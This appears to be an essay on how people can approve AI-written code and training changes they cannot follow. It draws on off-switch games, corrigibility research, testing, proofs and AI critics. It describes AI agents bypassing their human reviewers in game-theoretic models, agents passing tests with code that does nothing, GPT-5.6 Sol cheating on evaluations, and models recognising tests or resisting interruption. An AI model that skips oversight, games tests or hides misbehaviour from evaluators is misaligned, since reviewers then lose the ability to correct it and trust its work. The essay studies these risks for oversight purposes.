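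A reviewer who cannot follow a change at all has a π′ of zero, since her decision doesn't depend on the change's value. If she blocks some changes at random, Δ is negative and the AI would do better not to ask her. If she approves everything, and the AI expects the change to be good, Pr(*C*) is zero as well. Then Δ is zero and the AI neither gains nor loses by asking her, so even a short delay would be reason not to ask.

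The reviewer with the 30% detection rate is somewhere in between. If an AI knew her error rates and shared her company's view of the costs, it would gain by waiting for her review only when a fault cost between about 8 and 67 times what a good change gains. Her judgement should affect the decision in that same range. The AI would do better to merge the change without her if a fault cost less than that, and to drop the change if a fault cost more.

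*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the earlier analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Ryan Carey that an AI with wrong beliefs about the human's values or rationality may still resist correction. The AI may therefore be wrong to think it need not ask the human, which is the kind of mistake that asking was meant to catch.

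Developers could try to keep an AI permanently unsure of what people want, but this makes it less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows as the AI has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the AI can learn more about the human's preferences only from the human's decision. If it could learn about them another way, it might disable its off switch before deciding what to do.

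### When the AI knows something the reviewer does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, as well as her own preferences. Someone reviewing an AI-written change she can't follow lacks some of the AI's knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the AI and the human each have only part of the information.

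In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works properly on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
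|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 to her on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. Across all four combinations, the average payoff is 1.

The human and the AI can raise their average payoff to 7/4 if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. When it asks, the human knows the code is the newer one, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The best plan therefore has the AI bypassing her half the time, even though it wants exactly what she wants and she is perfectly rational.

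Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, there is a best plan in which it always defers to her. If she knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't, there is a best plan in which it never defers. Between these extremes, giving her more information does not reliably make the AI defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks her when she knows only the first digit of her version number, but it stops asking about one type of code when she knows the whole number.

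Better communication can make asking worthwhile again. If the AI could truthfully tell her which code it had, she would allow only the two combinations that work. The AI would then always defer, and the average payoff would be 2. This requires her to understand the message. Garber and colleagues show that when the AI can communicate only part of what it knows, letting it say more can make it defer less. Even explanations that are easy to follow may mislead a reviewer.

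The AI may not ask for approval even when it knows that its proposal is harmful. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that sees that a shelf will collapse if it makes a planned grab. The grab is worth −840 in this situation and 430 when the shelf is sound. The robot's supervisor can't see the shelf and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is unsafe, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. She would approve it if the robot asked, and asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot makes the grab without asking and the shelf collapses.

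Tong applies the same reasoning to a coding agent that discovers a hidden flaw while working for a chief executive who can't read code. In both cases, the solution is for the human to treat a request for approval as a warning that something is wrong and stop the action. The example is somewhat artificial because the agent can only act or ask. A real coding agent that knew its change was harmful and shared its user's goals could withdraw the change.

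A request for approval works as a warning only if the agent makes such requests selectively. When a company makes an agent submit every change, the reviewer learns nothing from the request itself. The company could recover some of that information by having the agent mark the changes it rates as likely to be wrong. These marks would help a reviewer decide where to spend her time, but only if the agent can recognise its own mistakes and reports them honestly.

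### What deference would have to rest on

Reviewers usually know some things that an AI doesn't, such as what the company has promised a regulator or which mistakes its users would not forgive. An AI that shared the company's aims would have reason to ask them about such things. It would have much less reason to ask a reviewer whether a change to the training code will work if the AI can tell and she can't. For that question, asking is worthwhile in these models only when her answer depends at least partly on whether the change is good.

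They also assume that the AI wants what the human wants. The changes people worry about most would come from an AI that no longer does, perhaps because of a mistake in its training. Such an AI could predict the reviewer's decision and still have no reason to respect it, and making her better informed might only give it more reason to avoid her. Its willingness to defer to her would therefore have to depend on something other than her insight.

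Some researchers want to build that disposition in directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an AI with five separate goals, each with its own weight. The first gives it +1 for waiting for a human decision and −1 for acting without one or switching itself off. The others cover keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weight on waiting is so large that no success at the task could make up for bypassing the human. Nayebi proves that such an AI waits regardless of what it and the human each know, and even if the human makes mistakes.

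*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes giving an AI the single goal of keeping a particular person able to correct it. The AI would obey her because disobeying would take away some of her power, whether or not it thought she was right.

One objection is that this means obeying bad decisions. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Smitha Milli and others showing that an AI can serve people who are not perfectly rational better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their orders. This is a good argument if the AI reliably understands those preferences. A company that needs human approval because it is unsure of its AI can't assume that it does, even if the AI is confident.

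Deference also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that a fully corrigible AI can still do more harm than good on average. He rules this out by adding the condition that the human stops the AI whenever stopping looks better than continuing, given what she knows. She doesn't have to understand everything, but she must judge the odds correctly. An AI's built-in disposition to defer would therefore preserve a reviewer's ability to refuse a change, but wouldn't make her any better at filtering out harmful ones.

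Nobody yet knows how to give a large language model this disposition with certainty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says only that there is hope an AI trained to be corrigible will stay corrigible in new situations. Nayebi's guarantees allow for imperfect training, but they weaken as the learnt goals diverge from the intended ones. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent arbitrarily modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible, although checks over a limited number of steps are possible.

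This is especially a problem for AI-written changes to training, because an agent that defers can still weaken deference in its successor, as in the interruption example. A reviewer who relies on the agent's deference because she can't follow its code would also need evidence that the next model will defer. In the meantime, a company can withhold the permissions an agent needs to merge its own changes. This makes the reviewer harder to bypass but doesn't give her better grounds for rejecting a change.

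## Approving on tests, proofs and track record

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. He argued that when people know little about the causes, careful testing gives them better grounds for trust than an explanation does. A reviewer could, by the same argument, approve an AI-written change she cannot follow, as long as someone had tested it well.

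London also points out that medical explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. Researchers stopped a large trial of vitamin supplements early because the people taking them were developing more cancer, not less. Explanations of how training shapes a model may be no more reliable. If an engineer has a convincing theory of why a new reward will make a model more honest, but a good trial contradicts it, she should believe the trial.

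Tests can also be reused. A team that spends a month building a good test can run it on every later change of the same kind, while a reviewer who spends a month understanding one change has to start again with the next.

London would restrict a system to the tasks people have tested it on, compare it with current practice, and keep auditing it. He discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment protected them. The prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have put people with asthma in danger. The person who approves a system doesn't need to know how it works, but she does need to know what the tests measured and whether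 that matches the decision she is making.

Not everyone in medicine goes as far as London. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against letting unexplained systems act autonomously, but not for rejecting all medical AI that lacks an explanation. By that standard, a coding agent that merges its own changes needs a stronger justification than one whose work a person tests and can reject.

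### What makes a trial informative

A drug trial is informative because of how researchers run it. They choose at random which patients get the drug, so that the two groups are otherwise alike. They decide in advance what to measure, and choose something that matters to patients, such as survival. They recruit people like those who will take the drug, and follow them long enough to see side effects. Where possible, the doctors who assess the patients don't know who received the drug.

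AI developers can sometimes make a cleaner comparison than doctors, who can't treat the same patient twice from the same condition. Developers can train two copies of a small model on the same data in the same order, one with the change and one without, and then repeat the experiment from different random starting points. The other requirements are harder to meet.

| Requirement | How far an AI-written change can meet it |
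|---|---|
| A fair comparison | Well for small models, but companies can rarely afford to repeat a full-sized training run |
| An outcome that matters | Well for speed or correct arithmetic, but developers have only rough measures of honesty or willingness to be corrected |
| Conditions like those of real use | Partly, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one |
| Enough time for harm to appear | Poorly, if the company wants to merge the change the same day |
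| Assessors with no stake in the result | Only if someone other than the agent and the engineer who wants the change chooses and scores the tests |

There is also a difference in what the trial covers. A drug company tests one compound and then sells the same compound to millions of people, but each AI-written change is new. A company can still build up a track record for the process that produces the changes. Suppose that *n* changes of a similar kind have gone through without a serious fault. If the true fault rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce the observed record less than 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 5% gives

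*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean changes, the fault rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. The company needs about 30,000 clean changes to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

A large AI company can reach that number quickly. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the number of changes landing in Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. But the calculation assumes that the company would have noticed any serious fault and that future changes will resemble past ones. A company that switches to a new coding model also can't assume that the old model's record still applies.

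### How the Claude Code team approves changes

The team behind Claude Code already relies heavily on this kind of evidence. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang call asking whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without causing more incidents or reverts (merges the team later undoes).

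Before Claude opens a pull request, it runs the tests, and a second agent that took no part in the work reviews the diff. Automated checks then run on each supported platform. Several agents look for bugs, others vote on whether each reported bug is real, and a separate automated review looks for security flaws. An unresolved finding from the bug review or the security review blocks the merge.

A classifier then determines how many people must approve the change. @IT, a Japanese technology publication, lists the levels in its summary of the team's post. Changes to documentation, features that only employees can use, and additions that stay behind a switch need no human approval if they pass the automated checks. Ordinary product changes and changes to sensitive areas, such as the automatic updater, need one approval. Changes to the riskiest code need two. A second classifier can flag a change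 for human review even when its risk level does not require one.

After a merge, new features usually go to Anthropic's employees first, and then to the public in stages. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems. They can turn a feature off with its switch, fix it with another change, or revert the merge.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. We would expect roughly this if tests and staged release were catching the problems that human reviewers used to catch by reading the code.

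However, the team reported these figures about its own product, and they do not show what caused the improvement. Claude may have become a better programmer. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%. Counting reverts also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, and may leave out broken features that engineers switched off instead of reverting.

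The checks may also be less independent than they look. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that all the AI reviewers are Claude. In paddo's own logs, a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had passed.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team has a complete mental model of Claude Code, and that the team doesn't think anyone needs one. When engineers want to understand part of the code, they ask Claude to explain it. This may be reasonable for a product whose faults usually show up quickly. But people still have to know the system well enough to decide which parts are risky, because misjudging a risky part as safe could let a dangerous change merge without human approval. The team also doesn't yet have a mechanism that automatically requires more approvals if reverts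 or incidents rise. According to @IT, its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person.

Meta has published more data on a similar system, its automated reviewer RADAR. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often.

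Much of this difference may arise because Meta sends RADAR the changes it expects to be safe. Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would cause 40% of the incidents, so a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause one as an unflagged change. Sorting changes by risk could therefore produce a large gap even if the automated review had no effect. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison isn't causal and that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident.

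RADAR also uses track records directly. Meta has standard prompts for recurring jobs, such as removing unused code, and an AI agent writes the changes. A job qualifies for merging without human review only if its changes have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and people have rejected or reverted few of them. The job must also have produced enough changes to make its record meaningful. Meta excludes jobs with words such as "test" in their names, so that the agent can't alter the tests that other approvals depend on without a person seeing it.

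### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A training change can pass its tests and still turn out badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to approve the update.

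The update combined changes that OpenAI had first tested separately. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had probably weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The model did well on standard tests of ability and behaviour. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

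The people deciding on the launch therefore had favourable numbers and a vague warning from testers. They also knew about the new reward. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts but decided that the positive signals from users mattered more, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

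The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in such tests, and the new reward was based on the same kind of rating. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter them and then do well in a test that counts their ratings. More users would have made the result more precise without correcting this error. The test was also too short for some of the harm to show. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully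 considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

London could reasonably reply that OpenAI ran a poor trial, and that a good one would have included a test for sycophancy. That test could have replaced an understanding of the network's inner workings, but choosing it would have required some understanding of the likely effects. Someone would have had to think about what a model might do to earn more approval from its users, and flattery is an obvious answer.

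OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the model's numerical results looked good. This gives a tester who cannot explain her unease a better chance of stopping a release.

### What a company can undo

OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o, so it could remove the faulty one before finding out exactly what had gone wrong. If a company can reverse a change quickly, it can reasonably approve it on weaker evidence.

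Fast reversal helps only once somebody has noticed the problem. Suppose a fault does one unit of harm a day and the company needs one day to undo it. The total harm is three units if people notice after two days, but about 90 if they notice after three months. In the second case, a faster reversal would prevent almost none of the harm. ChatGPT's flattery was easy to notice because it was visible in conversation and hundreds of millions of people used the product. A model's slight bias towards its own proposals when reviewing research might go unnoticed for much longer.

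Some effects remain after the company withdraws the model. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o but couldn't undo the advice the new version had given. If a flawed model has written code or training data for its successor, the company has to find those contributions and decide whether to discard them. If it has published the model's weights, it can't recall every copy. A model that had learnt to avoid interruption, as in the earlier example, might resist being withdrawn.

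It therefore makes sense to require the strictest approval just before a step that would be hard to reverse. A reviewer who doesn't fully understand a new reward might let an agent try it on a small, isolated model. She could require much better evidence before the company used it to train its main model, and better evidence still before the company let that model change other systems.

### When good results mislead

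Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* discusses a simple case at StrongDM, a security software company. In February 2026, three of its engineers announced that no human would write or review their code. They had found that their agents sometimes passed the tests with code that just returned "true" and did nothing useful.

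StrongDM responded by writing detailed scenarios of how customers would use the software and hiding them from the coding agents. It also built working copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. Hidden tests are much better evidence because an agent cannot write code just to fit them. But StrongDM used an AI to judge whether the software had satisfied the customer, and Stanford Law School's article warns that an AI builder and an AI inspector may have the same blind spots.

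Hidden tests also provide weaker evidence when an agent can keep trying. Suppose a useless program has a 1% chance of passing by luck. If an agent submits 100 such programs, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A reviewer who sees only the successful version might think the evidence is strong, so she needs to know how many attempts came before it and whether the agent learnt anything about the tests from its failures.

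Even professional evaluators can struggle to interpret a model's test results when it cheats. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model can complete in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup, for example by obtaining hidden information about the tests. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

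| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A company that reported only one row of the table would leave out the most important fact about the measurement, which is that the result depends on how cheating is counted. Counting cheating as failure may be right for judging whether a model does honest work, but it could understate what the model can do, so the lowest number isn't necessarily the safest one to use.

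Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate of 5%.

METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could also detect more dangerous tendencies. But it said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learnt to avoid detection. METR said ordinary tests before release can't settle whether this has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR also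 worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. It reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

When the same agent writes a change and its tests, it can also build the same misreading of the request into both. If an engineer asks for a model that stops when interrupted, the agent might take "interrupted" to mean that the program has crashed. It could then write a reward for handling crashes and a test that simulates them, and the new model would pass. Someone who wrote a test from the original request would probably include a case where a user tells the model to stop.

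Experiments have a similar weakness, because their results come from running code. A mistake in the code that calculates a score can make a bad training method look good. Researchers are likely to look for such a mistake when a result disappoints them, but they may not look as hard when the result is what they hoped for. A reviewer with limited time may therefore do better to read the scoring code than the change itself.

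Some faults show up only in a full-sized model, so tests before the merge can't catch them. The company can keep testing after each stage, but the original approval can't rest on those later results.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A mathematical proof can cover every possible case, not just the ones someone tested. People can accept a proof without following it if they use a proof assistant, a program such as Lean. The author writes a statement and its proof in a precise formal language, and every step of the proof must follow fixed rules. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks each step and rejects any that breaks the rules, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

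The reviewer then needs to read only the statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions it makes. The statement may fit on one page even if the proof is a thousand pages long. The reviewer also has to trust the kernel, but many people have examined it and use it for other proofs.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) shows how formal proofs change what reviewers have to check. In October the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported. When Lean has checked a result, mathematicians can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Otherwise, someone has to follow the whole argument, and few people are qualified to do that for even a handful of the manuscripts.

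Proofs can also make software more reliable. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a computer, and found errors in every one. One was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. The errors found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover.

Some changes to training code suit this approach well. Suppose that an agent speeds up training by dividing each batch of examples between two chips. The old code averaged the model's error over the whole batch. In the new code, each chip calculates the average for its own examples, and the program then averages the two results. If the chips have *n*₁ and *n*₂ examples, with average errors *m*₁ and *m*₂, the old code calculates

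(*n*₁*m*₁ + *n*₂*m*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂),

while the new code calculates (*m*₁ + *m*₂) / 2.

The average error over all examples always equals the average of the two chips' averages when both chips have the same number of examples, so a test that divides the batch evenly would pass. If one chip has 600 examples with an average error of 1 and the other has 400 with an average error of 2, the correct answer is 1.4, but the new code gives 1.5. An agent that tried to prove that the two versions always agree would fail because of cases like this.

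The agent could correct the code, or it could add the assumption that the chips always have equal numbers of examples. With that assumption, the proof would succeed and the kernel would accept it. The reviewer would have to notice and understand that one line of the statement, and find out whether the assumption holds in the company's training runs. She wouldn't need to understand how the chips exchange information.

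Rounding makes the statement harder to write. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶, because the computer can't store the extra digit. So it calculates (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ as 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 as 1. Faster code often adds numbers in a different order, so its results may not match the old ones exactly. The agent can instead prove that the difference never exceeds some limit. Someone then has to decide what limit is acceptable, and the proof doesn't establish how much error a training run can tolerate.

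A proof can also show that code has some safety properties. For example, it can show that a data filter never admits a file from a banned list, or that a reward function never gives more points for ignoring an interruption than for stopping. But a proof about the reward function would not show that a model trained with it will learn to stop.

Nobody can currently write a usable formal statement that a trained model will have good values. People disagree about what good values are, and even a narrower aim such as "the model will not resist correction" would need a definition of resistance that covered situations nobody has thought of. The statement would also have to describe weights that don't exist when the reviewer approves the training code. An agent could prove a property that is easier to define, but the reviewer would have to judge whether it was close enough to what she cared about.

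### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance from code to an AI's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions could affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a limit on probability, such as

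*P*(harm according to the world model) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest risk that people are willing to accept.

Imagine an AI that controls a boiler whose pressure must stay below 95. Engineers expect the pressure to rise by about 1 unit a minute, but to be cautious they use a world model in which it can rise by up to 3. The controller checks the pressure every minute and turns off the heat if the reading is 90 or more, which stops the rise at once. It leaves the heat on only when the reading is below 90, so the pressure can't reach 93 before the next check. The engineers can rely on this limit without understanding how the AI chooses its other settings. But if a faulty valve lets the pressure rise by 10 units a minute, the guarantee no longer applies.

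The world model needs only enough detail for the specification in question, and where feasible it should allow for worse effects than people expect. If this approach worked for AI-written changes, a reviewer could approve the world model and the specification once and then accept any change that came with a valid guarantee.

Critics doubt that people can build adequate world models for the most worrying dangers. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a symbolic model, not to the physical world, and that strong guarantees about complicated real systems are unlikely in the near future. Engineers can model a boiler using a few measurements they understand well, but a world model that could guarantee a chatbot won't manipulate anyone would have to predict how its words affect millions of different people.

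Supporters can reply that tests also depend on assumptions about the world, and that a formal guarantee at least requires people to write them down. That helps a reviewer, who can ask an expert about an explicit assumption. It helps less if an AI has to write the world model because no human can. The reviewer would then have to approve a description of the world that she doesn't fully understand, and an error in it could invalidate every guarantee based on it.

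### Trusting a successor nobody can predict

AI-written changes can produce a model more capable than its predecessor, which limits what anyone can know about the new model in advance. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) that if an AI could predict every action of a smarter successor, it would already be as smart as the successor. An AI therefore has to judge a smarter successor in more general terms.

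The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't predict all of its moves, but they had good reason to expect strong ones because they knew its goal and had seen it win. Judging a future AI this way is harder because its aims may be uncertain and it may act in situations where it has no track record.

Fallenstein and Soares review attempts to solve a mathematical version of the problem. Suppose that an AI takes an action only after proving that it is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called *T*. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same policy. To trust the successor in general, it would like to prove, for every possible action *b*:

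if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.

Löb's theorem makes this requirement hard to meet. It shows that if *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* can already prove *S*. If the AI could prove, for every action, that a proof of the action's safety means the action is safe, it could also prove that every action was safe, including the dangerous ones. It can prove this only for actions it could already show to be safe, and the point of building a successor was to go beyond those.

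The AI could give its successor a weaker set of axioms, whose reliability *T* can prove. But the successor would face the same problem when it built its own successor, so the axioms would become weaker with each generation. Researchers have found ways around parts of this problem in simplified settings. Fallenstein and Soares do not expect real AI systems to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they think this is the best formal model available for studying the question.

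The theorem still allows a human reviewer to trust a proof checker because other people have inspected it and it has a long record, neither of which has to be a proof inside the same system. But it does give a reason to be cautious about letting each model certify the next. If a company trusts its current model to write the tests for a successor, and the successor to write the tests for the model after that, a mistake in the first tests could affect every later approval. Someone would need evidence from outside those models to find it.

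## Using AI to explain and criticise the change

A reviewer who can't follow a change can ask another AI to help her. Much of the research on scalable oversight tests whether this works when the AI knows more than the person it is helping. The main reason to think it could work is that checking a flaw is often easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives bugs in code as an example and compares them to computer science problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check.

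In the exception-bonus example, if a second AI told the reviewer that code which suppresses every exception would earn 0.55 on average and honest code only 0.50, she wouldn't have to trust that claim. She could redo the sum in a minute and ask for a trial run to confirm the pass rates behind it.

She loses this advantage when the AI reports no faults. That gives her nothing specific to check, so she has to decide how much to trust the AI.

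### Summaries and explanations

The simplest kind of help is a summary. Another model might condense a 4,000-line diff to one page that lists the parts of training the agent changed and what could go wrong. The reviewer can check each statement against the diff. Omissions are much harder to notice, because she would have to read the whole diff to find them, which the summary was meant to spare her. As with tests, an agent that summarises its own change may repeat any misreading of the request.

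A fluent explanation can also lead reviewers to trust a change more than they should. When people accept an AI's wrong answer, researchers call it over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that this was the most common kind of error in studies of people making decisions with AI, and that earlier experiments had not shown that explanations reduce it. The paper argues that if checking an explanation is about as hard as doing the task alone, people have little reason to check and may just accept the answer. It also presents evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy enough.

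By that standard, "the new bonus makes programs more stable" is a poor explanation, since it is easy to read but hard to check. A better one would give the expected rewards for honest code and for code that suppresses exceptions, along with a command that reproduces both numbers.

A reviewer can also question the AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant answered difficult questions better than either did alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond a single exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from people giving their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise accepting the assistant's.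 That strategy no longer improves on the AI alone once the AI can correctly answer every question the person can.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people and questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-choice questions after chatting with a model that had got exactly three of them right when asked directly. Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. They answered 71% of the questions correctly, below the model's 75%.

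People correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, often because they had drawn contradictory statements out of it. But they also got about 100 of the 576 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly, so their overall accuracy was 71%. The half of participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, though their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

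### Critics that list faults

Another approach is to ask an AI only for faults. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had people read a passage and look for flaws in its summary. Other people had written some of the summaries to mislead, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Readers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, while readers who also saw eight criticisms written by a model found it 45% of the time. The share of readers' criticisms that were valid barely changed, from 73% without help to 71% with it, so readers were not just accepting everything the model suggested.

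Even with help, readers missed more than half of the planted flaws. There were also signs that the models could detect some poor answers without being able to describe what was wrong with them. A warning without an explanation might show a reviewer where to look, but it doesn't give her a specific fault to check.

OpenAI tried the idea on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), training a model called CriticGPT to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each one. They then rated several criticisms of the altered code, already knowing at least one thing a good criticism should mention. Training rewarded the kinds of criticism they rated highly.

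CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had introduced naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know the software libraries involved.

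CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a fault and a person rechecked the answer using its criticism, they found a serious problem 24% of the time. Without a criticism, a second contractor found one in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CriticGPT had flagged the answers in the first group, but a company could use a critic this way to decide what people should recheck.

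CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer criticisms included more real bugs but also more false ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, while reporting fewer false ones. Reducing false alarms is useful because each one could delay a sound change or persuade someone to "fix" code that already worked. But if the same pattern holds for AI-written changes, reviewers will also miss most of the faults that the critic misses.

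CriticGPT's developers tested it on short pieces of code, not on programs spread over many files or on bugs caused by many lines acting together. Today's critics are far more capable, but the changes they review are also much larger.

### Anthropic's figures for automated review

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a tool, released that March, in which several agents review each pull request and rank the bugs they find by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. The tool comments on a change but does not approve it.

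Before Anthropic used the tool on its own code, 16% of pull requests received substantive review comments. Afterwards 54% did.

| Size of pull request | Share with at least one finding | Average number of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |

Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The tool once warned that a one-line change would break a service's authentication, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught this on their own. The hope is that AI critics will catch faults like this one, which Anthropic describes as easy to read past but obvious once pointed out.

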